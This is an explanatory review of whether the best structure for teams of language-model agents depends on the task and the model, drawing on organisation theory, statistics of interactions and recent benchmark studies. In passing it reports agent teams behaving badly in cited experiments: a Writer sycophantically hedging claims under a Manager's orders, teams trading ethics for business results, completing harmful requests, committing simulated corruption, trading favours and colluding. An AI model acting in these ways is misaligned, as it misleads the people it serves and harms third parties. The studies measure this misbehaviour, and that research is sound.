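# Does the best way to organise a team of AI agents depend on the task and the model? The evidence and how to test it

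## How teams of AI agents are organised, and why one structure may not suit every case

A multi-agent system is a group of software agents that exchange messages while working on a shared task. In newer systems, a language model runs each agent, and the agents write to one another in ordinary sentences. The team needs rules for which agent proposes, reviews, decides and carries out the decision, and whether any of them may send work back. These rules are the team's governance structure, or structure for short. Engineers have borrowed structures from companies, committees and assembly lines, but their experiments have produced conflicting results about which works best, possibly because the answer depends on the task, the language model behind the agents, or the combination of the two.

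### Agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and usually a few tools, such as a search function or a program that runs code. When the model writes a request for a tool, the software around it, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. The harness also delivers prompts and, in a team, passes messages between agents. It enforces the team's structure, since each agent receives only the text the harness gives it.

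*Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a team as a set of language-model agents joined by one-way links. Each agent has a role, such as planner, coder or verifier. In every round, an agent adds the latest messages from the agents that link to it to the original task and writes a new response.

In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) built a team small enough to follow from start to finish. Five agents (a Researcher, an Analyst, a Writer, a Critic and a Manager) produce a business report on one gaming laptop, using its Amazon listing and customer reviews. They all read and add to a shared record called a blackboard.

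Suppose buyers of a laptop keep complaining about fan noise. The Researcher uses one tool to fetch the laptop's specifications and another to search its reviews, then posts what it finds. The Analyst, which has no tools, looks through these findings for patterns and root causes. It might find that most complaints come from people who play games for hours at a time. The Writer turns all this into a report with a technical specifications section. The Critic then uses a tool to check claims from the draft. The tool compares each claim with the stored data and labels it verified, partly verified or unverified.

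The Manager's role depends on the version of the team. In the flat version, it passes work forward and may comment, but its instructions don't allow it to make a worker redo a task. In the hierarchical version, it reviews the whole blackboard after every step. For example, if the Researcher has found specifications but no customer quotes, the Manager can order another search, and the harness adds that order to the Researcher's next input. The Manager can send work back at most twice per report.

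Finding out which version is better requires a score. A benchmark provides one by using a fixed set of tasks and a rule for marking the answers. SQuAD 2.0, for instance, is a set of reading-comprehension questions, some of which have no answer in the passage and should be left unanswered. The analysis in laptop reports has no answer key, so Agachan and colleagues had five language models grade it from 1 to 5.

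### The common structures

Eight arrangements recur in comparisons of agent teams. They differ in which agents communicate with each other and which can reject work, and it helps to consider these two differences separately.

| Structure | Who talks to whom | Who can reject work |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | Only the agent itself |
| Independent agents with an aggregator | Each agent sends its answer to the aggregator and sees no other agent's work | The aggregator can discard an answer, but sends nothing back |
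| Central coordinator | Workers talk only to the coordinator, which hands out subtasks and merges the results | The coordinator |
| Peer discussion | Every agent reads every other agent, often for several rounds | Nobody; agents can only persuade |
| Hybrid | Workers report to a coordinator and also message each other | Usually the coordinator |
| Chain | Each agent hands its output to the next | Nobody; work only moves forward |
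| Gated chain | As in a chain, with review stages along the way | The reviewer at each gate, who can end the task or return it for revision |
| Voting assembly | Members see the proposals, may debate them, then vote | A majority, or whatever share the voting rule demands |

The single-agent baseline is one agent doing the same task alone with the same tools. It is the standard for judging a team, and a team that cannot beat it adds cost without improving the result.

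Names for these structures vary a good deal between papers. Yang and colleagues sort teams by the shape of their links, into chains, stars, trees and densely connected graphs. A star is a central coordinator with workers around it, a tree puts coordinators under coordinators, and a graph in which every agent links to every other is a peer discussion. This vocabulary is useful, but it leaves out authority. A chain and a gated chain can have almost the same links but behave differently, because an agent in a gated chain may refuse what it receives. In both versions of the laptop team, for example, the Manager reads the workers' output and writes to them, but workers have to act on what it writes only in the hierarchical version.

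A real team can also fit more than one category. The agents in the flat laptop team work in sequence, as in a chain, but each can read everything on the blackboard, so the Critic has much more information than the Writer's last message. Gates and assemblies also have counterparts in politics, and one experiment compares seven political institutions as structures for agents.

### The idea that structure must fit circumstances

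Long before language models, researchers who studied firms in the 1960s came to suspect that no single structure works best everywhere. Their approach is called contingency theory because it holds that the best structure is contingent on a firm's circumstances.

Burns and Stalker (1961), in *The Management of Innovation*, described two extreme ways to organise a firm. A mechanistic firm divides work into specialised jobs with exact duties, keeps knowledge at the top and runs on instructions from superiors. In an organic firm, people redefine their jobs as they go, and authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem at hand. Burns and Stalker thought the mechanistic form suited stable conditions and the organic form suited changing ones, where problems keep arising that fall outside everyone's job. They did not consider the organic form better in general. It left many managers anxious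 about what they were supposed to do, and Burns and Stalker had seen nothing to justify introducing it in stable conditions.

Joan Woodward came to a similar view after surveying manufacturers in Essex, work she first reported in 1958 and described more fully in a 1965 book. She sorted production into single items and small batches, large batches and mass production, and continuous processes such as refining. According to the encyclopedia entry *Woodward, Joan*, technology accounted for many of the differences she found in firms' structure, such as the number of levels of management, how clearly a firm defined its roles and how much its staff put in writing. Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch added in 1967 that departments of one firm may face different amounts of uncertainty and develop different outlooks as a result, which makes them harder to coordinate.

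Galbraith (1968), in *Achieving Integration Through Information Systems*, summed up the shared conclusion as "no one best way to organize", but added that structure still affects performance, so a manager can't simply pick any. Galbraith's examples include a study of medical clinics that did the same kind of work. A rural clinic sent each patient on to the next doctor as the findings came in, with no schedule, and kept its doctors busy by letting patients queue. A clinic in a large city had patients who would not wait, so it booked appointments centrally. Missed appointments and doctors being called away still left each doctor idle for about fifteen minutes a day, so the clinic moved to a live scheduling system that added some $75,000 a year to its costs. Galbraith counted both clinics as effective. His *Organization Design* (1974) explains why uncertain tasks call for different structures,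 starting from Herbert Simon's theory of cognitive limits, which holds that people can process only so much information.

Van de Ven and Drazin (1984), in *The Concept of Fit in Contingency Theory*, complained that the theory's central notion, the "fit" between structure and circumstances, had no clear definition. Many early researchers showed that firms with a certain kind of work tended to have a certain kind of structure, but never measured whether the firms with the matching structure did better. People who compare agent teams can easily make the same mistake, for example by treating the fact that most coding teams use a reviewer as evidence that reviewers help with code.

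A proper test asks whether the advantage of one structure over another changes with the circumstances, which statisticians call an interaction. Van de Ven and Drazin found only a few studies that had tested this directly, and the results were mixed:

- Mohr examined 144 work units in 13 local health departments, expecting autocratic supervision to work best on routine tasks and democratic supervision on non-routine ones. The data did not bear this out. The style of supervision mattered more by itself than its match with the task.
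- Pennings looked at 40 branch offices of a brokerage firm and found no significant interactions between the offices' circumstances and their structure.
- Tushman compared about 40 research and development projects in one corporation. Teams on the successful projects communicated more when the task was complex, and teams on the unsuccessful ones did not, which supports the theory. But communication became more centralised as the environment became more changeable, the opposite of what he had predicted.

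Forty offices is a small sample for detecting an interaction, so Pennings's result hardly rules one out. Still, people claim that the best structure depends on circumstances with more confidence than the evidence supports. In research on human organisations, that claim was a hypothesis with some support and some failures, and researchers should probably treat it the same way for AI agents.

### From programmed agents to language models

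Computer scientists adopted the idea long before agents were built on language models. Horling and Lesser (2005), in *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms*, define the organisation of a multi-agent system as the roles, relationships and authority structures that govern its behaviour. They review nine types, including hierarchies, coalitions, teams and markets, and report general agreement that no single type suits all situations.

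In their account, a hierarchy works well when a task splits naturally into parts, because each agent then deals with only a few others. Data flow up the tree and control flows down. However, the agent at the top can become a bottleneck, and if it fails, the whole system may fail. Agents can reduce the load by summarising information on its way up, but they may leave out a detail that somebody needs. A very flat hierarchy can overload the agents that have many connections, while a very tall one is slow. Several of these problems also arise, almost unchanged, in teams of language models. For example, a coordinator that receives ten long reports has much the same choice between reading too much text and relying on summaries that omit details.

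The older research applies least well to authority. In a classical system, the programmer fixed how an agent responded to an order. The agent received a task and returned a result. Agachan and colleagues point out that an order to a language-model agent also becomes part of the text from which the model generates its next output, so it can change how the agent writes as well as what it does.

The agents wrote reports on 43 laptops, once as a flat team and once as a hierarchy, with the same models in the same roles. The hierarchical Writer's first draft contained about as many hedging words, such as "may" and "could", as the flat team's report. In the 31 runs with a second draft, that draft had nearly two more hedges per thousand words than the first, though the typical revision kept 88% of the text. So the Writer mostly left its analysis alone and softened the claims. The model graders slightly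 preferred the flat reports. Of two human readers who compared 20 pairs, one favoured the flat reports and the other the hierarchical ones. The word counts are better evidence because they do not depend on taste, although they cannot distinguish evasion from honest doubt.

The Writer in this experiment faced no penalty for ignoring the Manager. Agachan and colleagues therefore attribute its compliance to the models themselves, particularly to their training on human feedback, which earlier research has linked to sycophancy, a tendency to give in to whoever corrects them. If they are right, the response to authority should vary between models, because developers train them differently. The same order might lead one model to weaken a sound claim and another to defend it. The laptop experiment does not show how large these differences are, because it filled the roles at random from a pool of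 five models and its main comparison averages over them.

### Structure, task and model

That leaves three factors to vary: the structure, the task and the model. Yang and colleagues compared four structures (a chain, a star, a debate and a graph) on three benchmarks, once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4o. Both are OpenAI models that are now well out of date. Scores differed by up to 10% between structures, and the researchers concluded that different tasks may need different structures.

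*OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared a flat team with a company-style hierarchy in which one layer of agents plans, another drafts and reviews, and a last one finalises the answer and checks its format. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, the hierarchy scored 63 out of 100 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 31 for the flat team. But on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about long stories, the same model did better in the flat team, scoring 69% compared with 59.5% in the hierarchy.

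Changing the model on MuSR also changed which structure scored higher. GPT-5 mini scored 64.8% in the hierarchy and 62.5% in the flat team. This reversal is much less certain, because the flat team's score had a standard deviation of 5.8 points across repeated runs, more than twice the 2.3-point gap.

An engineer who had read only the SQuAD result would choose the hierarchy. On a task more like MuSR, with GPT-OSS-120B as the model, that choice would lower the score by nearly ten points. Most advice about agent teams comes from one system, tested on a few tasks with the models current at the time, and the people who follow it will soon be using the same structure with a newer model.

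## Stating the claim: best at what, and dependent in which sense

People who write that the best structure "depends" may mean that it depends on the task, on the model, or on the combination of the two. These are separate claims, and one experiment can support one of them and count against another. People also often don't say what they mean by "best".

### Four claims in one phrase

Suppose an engineer tries every structure on every task with every model. One combination of the three is a cell, and one complete execution of a cell's tasks is a run. The score of any run is then a sum:

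score = overall average + structure + task + model + (structure × task) + (structure × model) + (task × model) + (structure × task × model) + chance

The crosses stand for combinations, not multiplication. The structure term is how many points a structure scores above or below the average across all the tasks and models in the experiment. The task and model terms work the same way. A combined term is the part of the score that the simpler terms don't account for. For example, if gated chains score 5 points above average and coding tasks score 10 points below, a gated chain should score 5 points below average on coding. If it scores 3 points above average instead, the structure × task term is 8 points. The chance term is the variation between runs of the same cell.

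To choose between two structures, the engineer needs only the contrast, the difference between their scores on the same task with the same model. The task, model and task × model terms are the same for both structures, so they cancel. Apart from chance, four terms remain, and each corresponds to a different claim.

| Term | Claim |
|---|---|
| Structure | Some structures score higher than others on average |
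| Structure × task | The contrast changes with the task |
| Structure × model | The contrast changes with the model |
| Structure × task × model | The way the contrast changes with the task is itself different for different models |

The last three are interactions. The three-way interaction at the bottom affects how much testing each new model needs. If it is close to zero, an engineer can learn with one model which tasks favour which structure and apply that pattern to the next, correcting only for a general shift. If it is large, every new model needs testing on every kind of task.

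*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results that look like a three-way interaction. It compares single agents with teams on three kinds of work in which unethical choices could improve business results. Consulting proposals could raise profits by harming people, a news recommender could win more views by promoting misinformation, and a treatment policy for intensive care could save money by missing cases of sepsis. The work received separate scores for business success and ethics, each from 0 to 1.

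With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored lower on ethics than single agents on all three kinds of work, by 0.483 on consulting, 0.142 on news and 0.154 on sepsis. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap shrank to 0.045 on consulting and 0.007 on sepsis but stayed at 0.142 on news. Shen and colleagues fitted a separate equation to each kind of work, so they never directly tested the three-way interaction between organisation, task and model. Their ethics scores also measure different things, such as a grader's marks in one case and missed patients in another. Still, a difference in units could not explain why the gap nearly closed for two kinds of work and stayed the same for the third.

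### Two structures, two tasks

The smallest experiment that can show an interaction has two structures and two kinds of task. The percentages below are invented.

| Case | Tasks | Chain | Gated chain | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap changes size | Hard | 25% | 50% | +25 |
| | Easy | 75% | 90% | +15 |
| The winner changes | Hard | 25% | 50% | +25 |
| | Easy | 90% | 75% | −15 |

In the first case the gated chain does better on both kinds of task, but its lead is 10 points larger on the hard ones. That 10-point difference is the interaction. The gated chain's 50% on hard tasks can be written as the overall average of 60, plus 10 for the structure, minus 22.5 for the difficulty of the task, plus 2.5 for the combination of structure and difficulty.

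In the second case the two scores on easy tasks are swapped, so the contrast changes sign, which is called a crossover interaction. The gated chain still has the higher average, 62.5% against 57.5%, so an engineer who looked only at the averages would use it everywhere and lose 15 points on easy tasks.

Both cases would justify saying that the advantage of a gate depends on the task, but only the second gives the engineer a reason to do something different for different tasks.

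### Interactions that come and go with the scale

The interaction in the first case also depends on measuring success in percentage points. Adding the gate triples the chain's odds of success on both hard tasks (from 1 to 3 up to 1 to 1) and easy tasks (from 3 to 1 up to 9 to 1). Log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, turn equal ratios into equal differences, so on that scale both contrasts are 1.10 and the interaction is exactly zero.

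The share of failures removed gives a third answer: the gate seems to help more on easy tasks. It cuts the failure rate by 60% on easy tasks (from 25% to 10%) and by a third on hard ones (from 75% to 50%). All of these scales are valid. Percentage points are probably the most useful for someone who pays for completed tasks, while the share of failures removed better reflects what a reviewer does.

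Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained the problem using memory experiments. Suppose people's recall falls further between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another. They may not be forgetting faster in that condition, because the percentage of correct answers is only an indirect measure of how much information they have kept, and the relation between the two may be curved. Depending on the curve, the same data fit faster, equal or slower forgetting. Loftus concluded that if researchers know only that better memory produces more correct answers, they can interpret only crossover interactions.

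An order-preserving rescaling can change the distance between two scores but not which is higher, so 90 stays above 75. In the second case above, the chain therefore wins on easy tasks and loses on hard ones whichever such scale is used.

Loftus used the word "crossover" a little more broadly than an engineer needs to, because it also covered cases where the *tasks* change order. Suppose a chain scores 40% on task A and 60% on task B, while a gated chain scores 80% and 70%. Task A is harder than task B for the chain but easier for the gated chain, and no rescaling can remove this reversal. But the gated chain scores higher on both tasks, so the choice of structure stays the same.

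Without a crossover, a claim of dependence can tell the reader very little. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a guide for medical researchers, points out that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of two scales, differences or ratios. Structures and tasks both affect scores, so a claim that the contrast between structures varies with the task is almost certain to be right if it doesn't name a scale.

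A two-by-two experiment has three effects (here structure, task and their interaction), and according to *Buy three but get only two*, the smallest is never safe to interpret. Readers can use this as a quick check on published tables. In the first case the interaction is the smallest effect, and changing the scale removed it. In the second case the smallest effect is the average advantage of the gated chain, which also disappears on the log-odds scale because the two structures have exactly the same average there. So when there is a crossover, the overall winner may depend on the scale.

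Ceilings are the simplest version of the problem. If a chain already completes 97% of the easy tasks, adding a reviewer can raise that by at most 3 points, so a useful reviewer will seem to help only on hard tasks. Log-odds don't help if both structures score 100%, because they are then infinite. Floors cause the same problem when scores are near zero. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a simulated fishery in which agents write their own rules. Self-governance raised the share of groups that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but this advantage disappeared when fish were fatally scarce. In the scarce version, however, the harvest could not feed all five agents whatever they did, so any rules could do little to keep the whole group alive.

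Rescaling the scores cannot create or remove a crossover, but chance can. Two structures with equal true scores will swap places from one benchmark to the next about half the time. Crossovers in average grades need more care, because rescaling the individual grades can change which team has the higher average, even if the grades stay in the same order. Suppose one team's two reports get grades of 3 and 3, and another team's get 1 and 4. The first team has the higher average, but if a 4 is really worth 10 and the other grades keep their values, the second team does.

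### Regret

Regret is the average score lost by using one fixed structure instead of the best one for each situation. In each situation, the loss is the highest score among the tested structures minus the fixed structure's score. The average gives more weight to situations that come up more often.

In the first case the gated chain has no regret, since it scores highest on both kinds of task. In the second it loses nothing on hard tasks and 15 points on easy ones. If the two kinds are equally common, its regret is 7.5 points and the chain's is 12.5. If fewer than 37.5% of the tasks are hard, the chain becomes the better fixed choice, although none of the four scores has changed.

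A significance test instead checks whether data like these would be surprising if there were no interaction. With enough runs, the first case would easily reach significance, but the engineer should still use a gated chain for everything. In a small experiment, the second case might not reach significance, and an engineer who took that to mean "no difference" could keep losing 7.5 points. Regret is in the same units as the score, so it can be compared with costs. In the second case, choosing perfectly for each task would add at most 7.5 points to the gated chain's score. If sorting the tasks costs more than that gain is worth, it is sensible to use one structure for everything.

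The highest of several noisy scores is usually a bit lucky, so chance alone produces some regret. Estimates of regret that aren't based on repeated runs therefore tend to be too large.

### Best at what

All of this assumes a single score. Real comparisons usually have several, and they often disagree about the winner.

*Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?* (Caldeira and Banerjee, 2025) compares three versions of a team that differ only in where the team checks its work. The team has three agents that work in sequence. The first classifies a question, the second retrieves information and drafts an answer, and the third shortens the answer. In the centralised version, the work is checked once, at the end. In the distributed version, every agent checks its own output and tries again if that output falls short. The hybrid version skips some checks when confidence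 in the retrieved information is high. All three versions answered the same 50 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark.

| Measure | Centralised | Distributed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency (0 to 1) | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Answer relevancy (0 to 1) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Task completion (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Seconds per question | 22.0 | 102.4 | 20.9 |

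The distributed version scored highest on transparency but took almost five times as long. With 50 questions and one setup, the differences of a few hundredths in the other rows are too small to interpret. The transparency difference is larger, but its meaning depends on how transparency is defined. When describing the three designs, Caldeira and Banerjee rate centralised control highly on transparency because one controller leaves one trail of decisions to follow. In the experiment, they used a language model to grade how clearly the agents explained their reasoning and use of tools, and agents that keep checking themselves have more opportunity to explain. They also recommend distributed control for medical diagnostics and centralised control for financial reporting, but an experiment with one task can't test whether the best design depends on the task.

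In another experiment, whether there is a crossover depends on which outcome is measured. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which eight agents fish from a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. In each of six rounds, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and the remaining fish multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3. The simulation ends if fewer than about 5 tons remain. Some groups have no leader, and some have a fixed leader with one of four personalities, from altruistic to competitive. In the other groups, four candidates propose policies each round and the agents elect one candidate by simple plurality.

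Across all models and settings, groups with elected leaders lasted 128.6% longer than leaderless groups and caught 55.4% more fish in total. The researchers call the total catch social welfare. The figures below are for groups instructed to be honest. The equality index is 1 when all agents catch the same amount.

| Model | Welfare, elected | Welfare, no leader | Equality, elected | Equality, no leader |
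|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 179 | 118 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1 | 178 | 153 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 213 | 114 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

Elections raise welfare with every model, by 25 to 99, but they make the catch less equal with GPT-4.1 and more equal with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both differences in equality are around 0.2, with reported uncertainties of 0.01 or 0.02, and the same reversal appears when the instructions allow agents to deceive each other. This is one of the clearer crossovers between models in this literature, and it does not appear in the welfare results.

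Elections change more than the rules, because they also bring four candidates with strong personalities into the group, and a competitive candidate takes a large catch whether or not it wins. With GPT-4o, elected leaders averaged 179 and fixed leaders 167. The 167 is an average over four personalities, so it represents a leader appointed at random. It includes competitive leaders, whose groups usually emptied the lake in the first round. A fixed leader who cared about both its own catch and the group's reached 221, which is higher than the average for elected leaders.

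### When the graders disagree

Even when people agree on the outcome, such as the quality of a design, they still have to decide who judges it. Kanamarlapudi and K (2026), in *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement*, compared 12 structures on eight software-design tasks, from a URL shortener to a collaborative editor, with Gemini 2.5 Pro producing the designs. They derived the 12 structures from the eight combinations of three two-way choices (central or shared authority, identical or specialised roles, cooperative or adversarial interaction). They report 520 runs, although 12 structures, eight tasks and five repetitions make 480.

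Two Claude models and GPT-OSS then graded every design from 1 to 5 on 12 aspects of quality. The combined score gives each Claude model's grades twice the weight of GPT-OSS's.

| Structure | GPT-OSS 120B | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Combined | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who orders rewrites | 4.415 | 4.553 | 4.834 | 4.637 | $0.43 |
| Reviewer from another model family | 4.473 | 4.406 | 4.872 | 4.606 | $0.27 |
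| Rotating leader | 4.466 | 4.459 | 4.799 | 4.596 | $0.54 |
| One agent, one attempt | 4.342 | 4.361 | 4.754 | 4.514 | $0.08 |
| Three designs, simple merge | 3.944 | 3.443 | 3.965 | 3.752 | $0.34 |

Kanamarlapudi and K write that all three graders put the reviewer who orders rewrites first, but in their own scores only Opus does. GPT-OSS and Sonnet prefer the reviewer from another model family, which Opus places fourth. The ranking of structures therefore depends on the grader, and the overall winner reflects the choice of graders and weights. Equal weights would give the same winner, but two of the three graders would still be Claude models. GPT-OSS also took part in two of the structures, as the outside reviewer and as a member of the rotating team, and it graded those two highest. It may prefer designs that it helped to revise, though Sonnet had no such reason to favour the outside reviewer.

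The graders' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level), was 0.81 for the merged designs and as low as 0.42 for the best structures. The graders agree on which designs are bad but not on which of several good ones is best. The scores are also close to the maximum, especially Sonnet's, so good structures can't differ much in score.

The effect of structure in this experiment depends heavily on the three structures that merge designs. The choice of structure accounts for 64% of the variation in scores across all 12 structures, but only 14.5% when those three are excluded. The merging agent received about 25,000 tokens (word fragments) of designs and wrote back only about 5,000, so much of the failure may come from that agent writing too little rather than from parallel work itself. The reviewer's instructions also mattered. A structure whose reviewer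 only accepted or rejected designs came eighth, and according to Kanamarlapudi and K, it differed from the winner only in those instructions. Changing the prompt therefore made more difference than most changes of structure.

They had expected teams to help mainly on complex tasks, but that did not happen. The reviewer who orders rewrites beat the one who only accepts or rejects at every level of complexity, by 0.18 points on simple tasks, 0.09 on medium ones and 0.13 on complex ones. A single model wrote nearly all the designs, so the experiment can't show whether the ranking depends on the model. A buyer who cares about cost might prefer one agent with one attempt, which scores about 0.12 points below the winner on a five-point scale and costs less than a fifth as much.

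### Structures scored on harm and rule-breaking

A team can also do its job well while causing harm. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, the teams that scored lower on ethics with Opus 4.1 also scored higher on business success, so which teams were best depends on the score used.

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, measured teams' completion rates on ordinary and harmful tasks. In one team on browser tasks, a coordinator running GPT-4o gave its worker one action at a time. This team completed 93% of the ordinary tasks and 3% of the harmful ones. Another team, with a coordinator and two specialists, completed 95% of the ordinary tasks and 38% of the harmful ones. The teams differed by only one ordinary task out of 42, so a comparison based on ordinary tasks alone would miss the much larger difference on harmful ones.

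The structure that takes one action at a time was safer than a single agent on browser tasks, where it completed 3% of harmful requests against 10%, but less safe on code-writing tasks, where it completed 25% against 9.4%. With 100 harmful browser requests, the first difference could be due to chance, but the larger difference on 160 code-writing requests is much harder to explain that way. Hagag and colleagues ran six models on the browser tasks and found that the direction of such effects also varied between models.

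In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) simulated governments whose ministries, courts and banks were agents. They compared a "communist" template with a concentrated executive, a "socialist" one with an elected parliament and formal roles for labour groups, and a "US federal" one with separate branches. These names refer to invented rules and don't describe real countries. A separate model looked for corruption and other abuses, and a run counted as a failure if it contained at least one clear case.

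| Model | Communist | Socialist | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The worst structure is the communist template for GPT-5 mini and the federal one for Claude. But each figure comes from only 8 to 12 runs, and for GPT-5 mini the difference is between 7 failures in 8 runs and 9 in 12. Even if the reversal is real, it doesn't affect regret for these two models, because the socialist template has the fewest failures with both. Qwen3.5-4B failed in every run, which is the ceiling, so its results can't be used to rank the structures. S P and Kumaraguru conclude that structure matters more than the model, but only for models below that ceiling. The federal template also has 28 agents, compared with 21 and 23 in the others, which may give it more chances to produce the one bad episode that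 makes a run a failure.

Models can also respond differently to the same rule change. In the workplace games of *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), some models traded private favours only when the manager's job came with a salary. Claude traded them under both rules, and its rate rose slightly with the salary, from 20.0 to 23.8 deals per 100 agent-rounds. GPT-4o made no deals under either rule. A test under the unpaid rule alone would have shown no difference in deal-making between GPT-4o and the models that changed.

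Not every study finds such differences. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports on simulated markets in which agents run competing firms and may collude. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without governance, in 44.4% under a regime called "Constitutional" and in 5.6% under one called "Institutional", which included fines. The direction was the same in all six combinations of models, so there was no crossover. The test across those combinations gave a p-value of 0.0312, the smallest that a two-sided test of this kind can produce with six cases. Although each regime had 90 runs, the sample for the claim that the result holds across models is six. The firms also earned less under the regime with fines, so the best structure for customers was not the best for the firms.

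### A claim that could turn out false

"The structure should fit the task" is compatible with every result in this section. A claim that someone could refute has to name the structures, the outcome and its scale, the tasks, the models, what stays the same between the structures, and the smallest difference that would matter. For dependence on the task, it could take this form:

> With [models] and the same [tools and budget], structure A beats structure B by at least [d] on [outcome, in stated units] for [one kind of task], and B beats A by at least [d] for [another kind]. On [this mix of tasks], using A for everything therefore does at least [r] worse than using the better structure for each kind.

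A specific version of the claim would be that, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini and the same tools and token budget, a gated chain completes at least 5 percentage points more of the coding tasks than a chain does, but correctly answers at least 5 points fewer of the reading-comprehension questions. If the two kinds of task are equally common, using the gated chain for everything would then score at least 2.5 points lower overall than using the better method for each kind.

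The claim is false if, with either model, the gated chain's lead on coding or the chain's lead on reading is reliably below 5 points. If the plausible values for a lead fall on both sides of 5 points, the experiment was too small to decide. A claim that the best organisation depends on the model has the same form, but compares two models instead of two kinds of task. For the three-way claim, the engineer has to write down before the first run which organisation will win in each of at least four cells, covering two kinds of task with each of two models.

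## Worked example: seven political institutions, three models and two benchmarks

In April 2026 researchers released SocialSystemArena, a framework that turns seven historical political institutions into teams of AI agents. They ran the seven teams and a single agent with three models on two benchmarks, for 48 combinations. Because the structure, model and task all vary, the results bear on whether the best structure depends on the task, the model or both. The researchers conclude that no institution is best everywhere, and that the right choice depends on the task and the model together. Their tables support part of this conclusion but contradict some of the statements that accompany it.

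### The teams

The researchers describe each institution by who proposes, who reviews, who executes and how the team corrects errors. They arrive at four patterns.

| Pattern | Institutions | Equivalent structure |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Qin-Han China, the Soviet party-state, the Mongol Empire | Chain |
| Gated pipeline | Tang China, the US federal government | Gated chain |
| Autonomous cluster | Edo Japan | Parallel units with little coordination |
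| Consensus | Classical Athens | Voting assembly |

The teams resemble the historical institutions less than their names suggest. Athens, for example, consists mainly of seven agents with different political leanings, such as a fiscal conservative and a civil libertarian, who all vote at the same time and decide by simple majority. An executor called the Strategos then carries out the decision, and an auditor steps in only if the Strategos raises a dispute.

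At the Tang court, one department drafted edicts, a second (the Menxia) reviewed them and a third carried them out. The Tang team has one gate, where an agent playing the Menxia can send a proposal back for revision. The US federal team has five gates, and a rejection at any of them ends the task.

All eight structures run on the same software. It builds each agent's prompt from a persona, the state and history of the task, descriptions of the tools available at that stage, and instructions about the form of the answer. A reviewer, for instance, has to state whether it approves or rejects. A separate adapter for each model converts the prompt into the provider's format and extracts the decision from the reply. Plug-ins can add further behaviour. One, the monitor, is an extra agent that reads the team's record after each step and can issue a warning or force a decision.

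The models are MiniMax M2.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, both from Chinese developers, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers chose them for price, easy access and variety of provider. They report one run for each combination of institution, model and benchmark.

### The two benchmarks

PinchBench is a set of office and coding tasks for OpenClaw, a harness that lets a model work with files, web searches and other programs. PinchBench's *Claw-some AI Agent Testing* lists the 23 tasks in the version the researchers used. They include making a calendar file, looking up a share price, writing a weather script, sorting email, explaining a technical PDF in simple language and generating an image. Python functions grade some tasks by checking the files and the record of what the agent did. Claude Opus grades others against a rubric, and some are graded both ways.

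The makers have since replaced this version with one of 148 tasks. Kilo's *PinchBench 2.0 is here* lists several faults in the old one. At least one task was nearly impossible, with a 95% failure rate across 90% of models. The grader sometimes started before the record of a run was complete, which produced wrong scores without warning. The public leaderboard averaged only the tasks an agent had completed, so an agent that ran one easy task could overtake one that ran all 23.

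OpenClaw Report (2026) adds that nearly every model scored close to zero on generating an image, possibly because the test environment did not always provide an image-generation tool.

In *fix*, zhaixccc (2026), a contributor to the project, reported more problems found while running the benchmark on Windows. Clearing up after one task could crash the software, and every later task then scored zero. The software also deleted files that the agent needed at the start of each task, so from the second task onwards the agent repeated its first-time set-up and gave useless answers. In the memory task, the grader did not recognise OpenClaw's own name for the tool that reads files. The maintainers accepted the repairs on 31 March 2026, weeks before the study came out.

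ClaweBench, the second benchmark, has 104 longer tasks in 24 categories and six levels of difficulty. It looks like an early or partial release of *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which now has 300 tasks. *Reward Engine* (2026) also uses 104 task versions from Claw-Eval, drawn from only 68 scenarios because 36 appear in two languages. If ClaweBench is the same set, it provides much less independent evidence than 104 separate scenarios would.

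### Results on PinchBench

Each entry below shows the average score in per cent and, in brackets, how many of the 23 tasks scored exactly zero.

| Structure | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1 (15) | 21.7 (18) | 63.8 (4) |
| Qin-Han | 79.5 (2) | 30.2 (16) | 65.3 (4) |
| Soviet | 61.6 (8) | 8.7 (21) | 63.4 (4) |
| Mongol | 59.3 (7) | **67.3** (5) | 46.3 (9) |
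| Tang | **88.2** (0) | 21.6 (18) | 27.2 (15) |
| US federal | 43.0 (12) | 13.0 (20) | 51.1 (9) |
| Edo | 83.7 (1) | 12.3 (20) | **87.7** (0) |
| Athens | 68.4 (6) | 12.9 (20) | 57.9 (8) |

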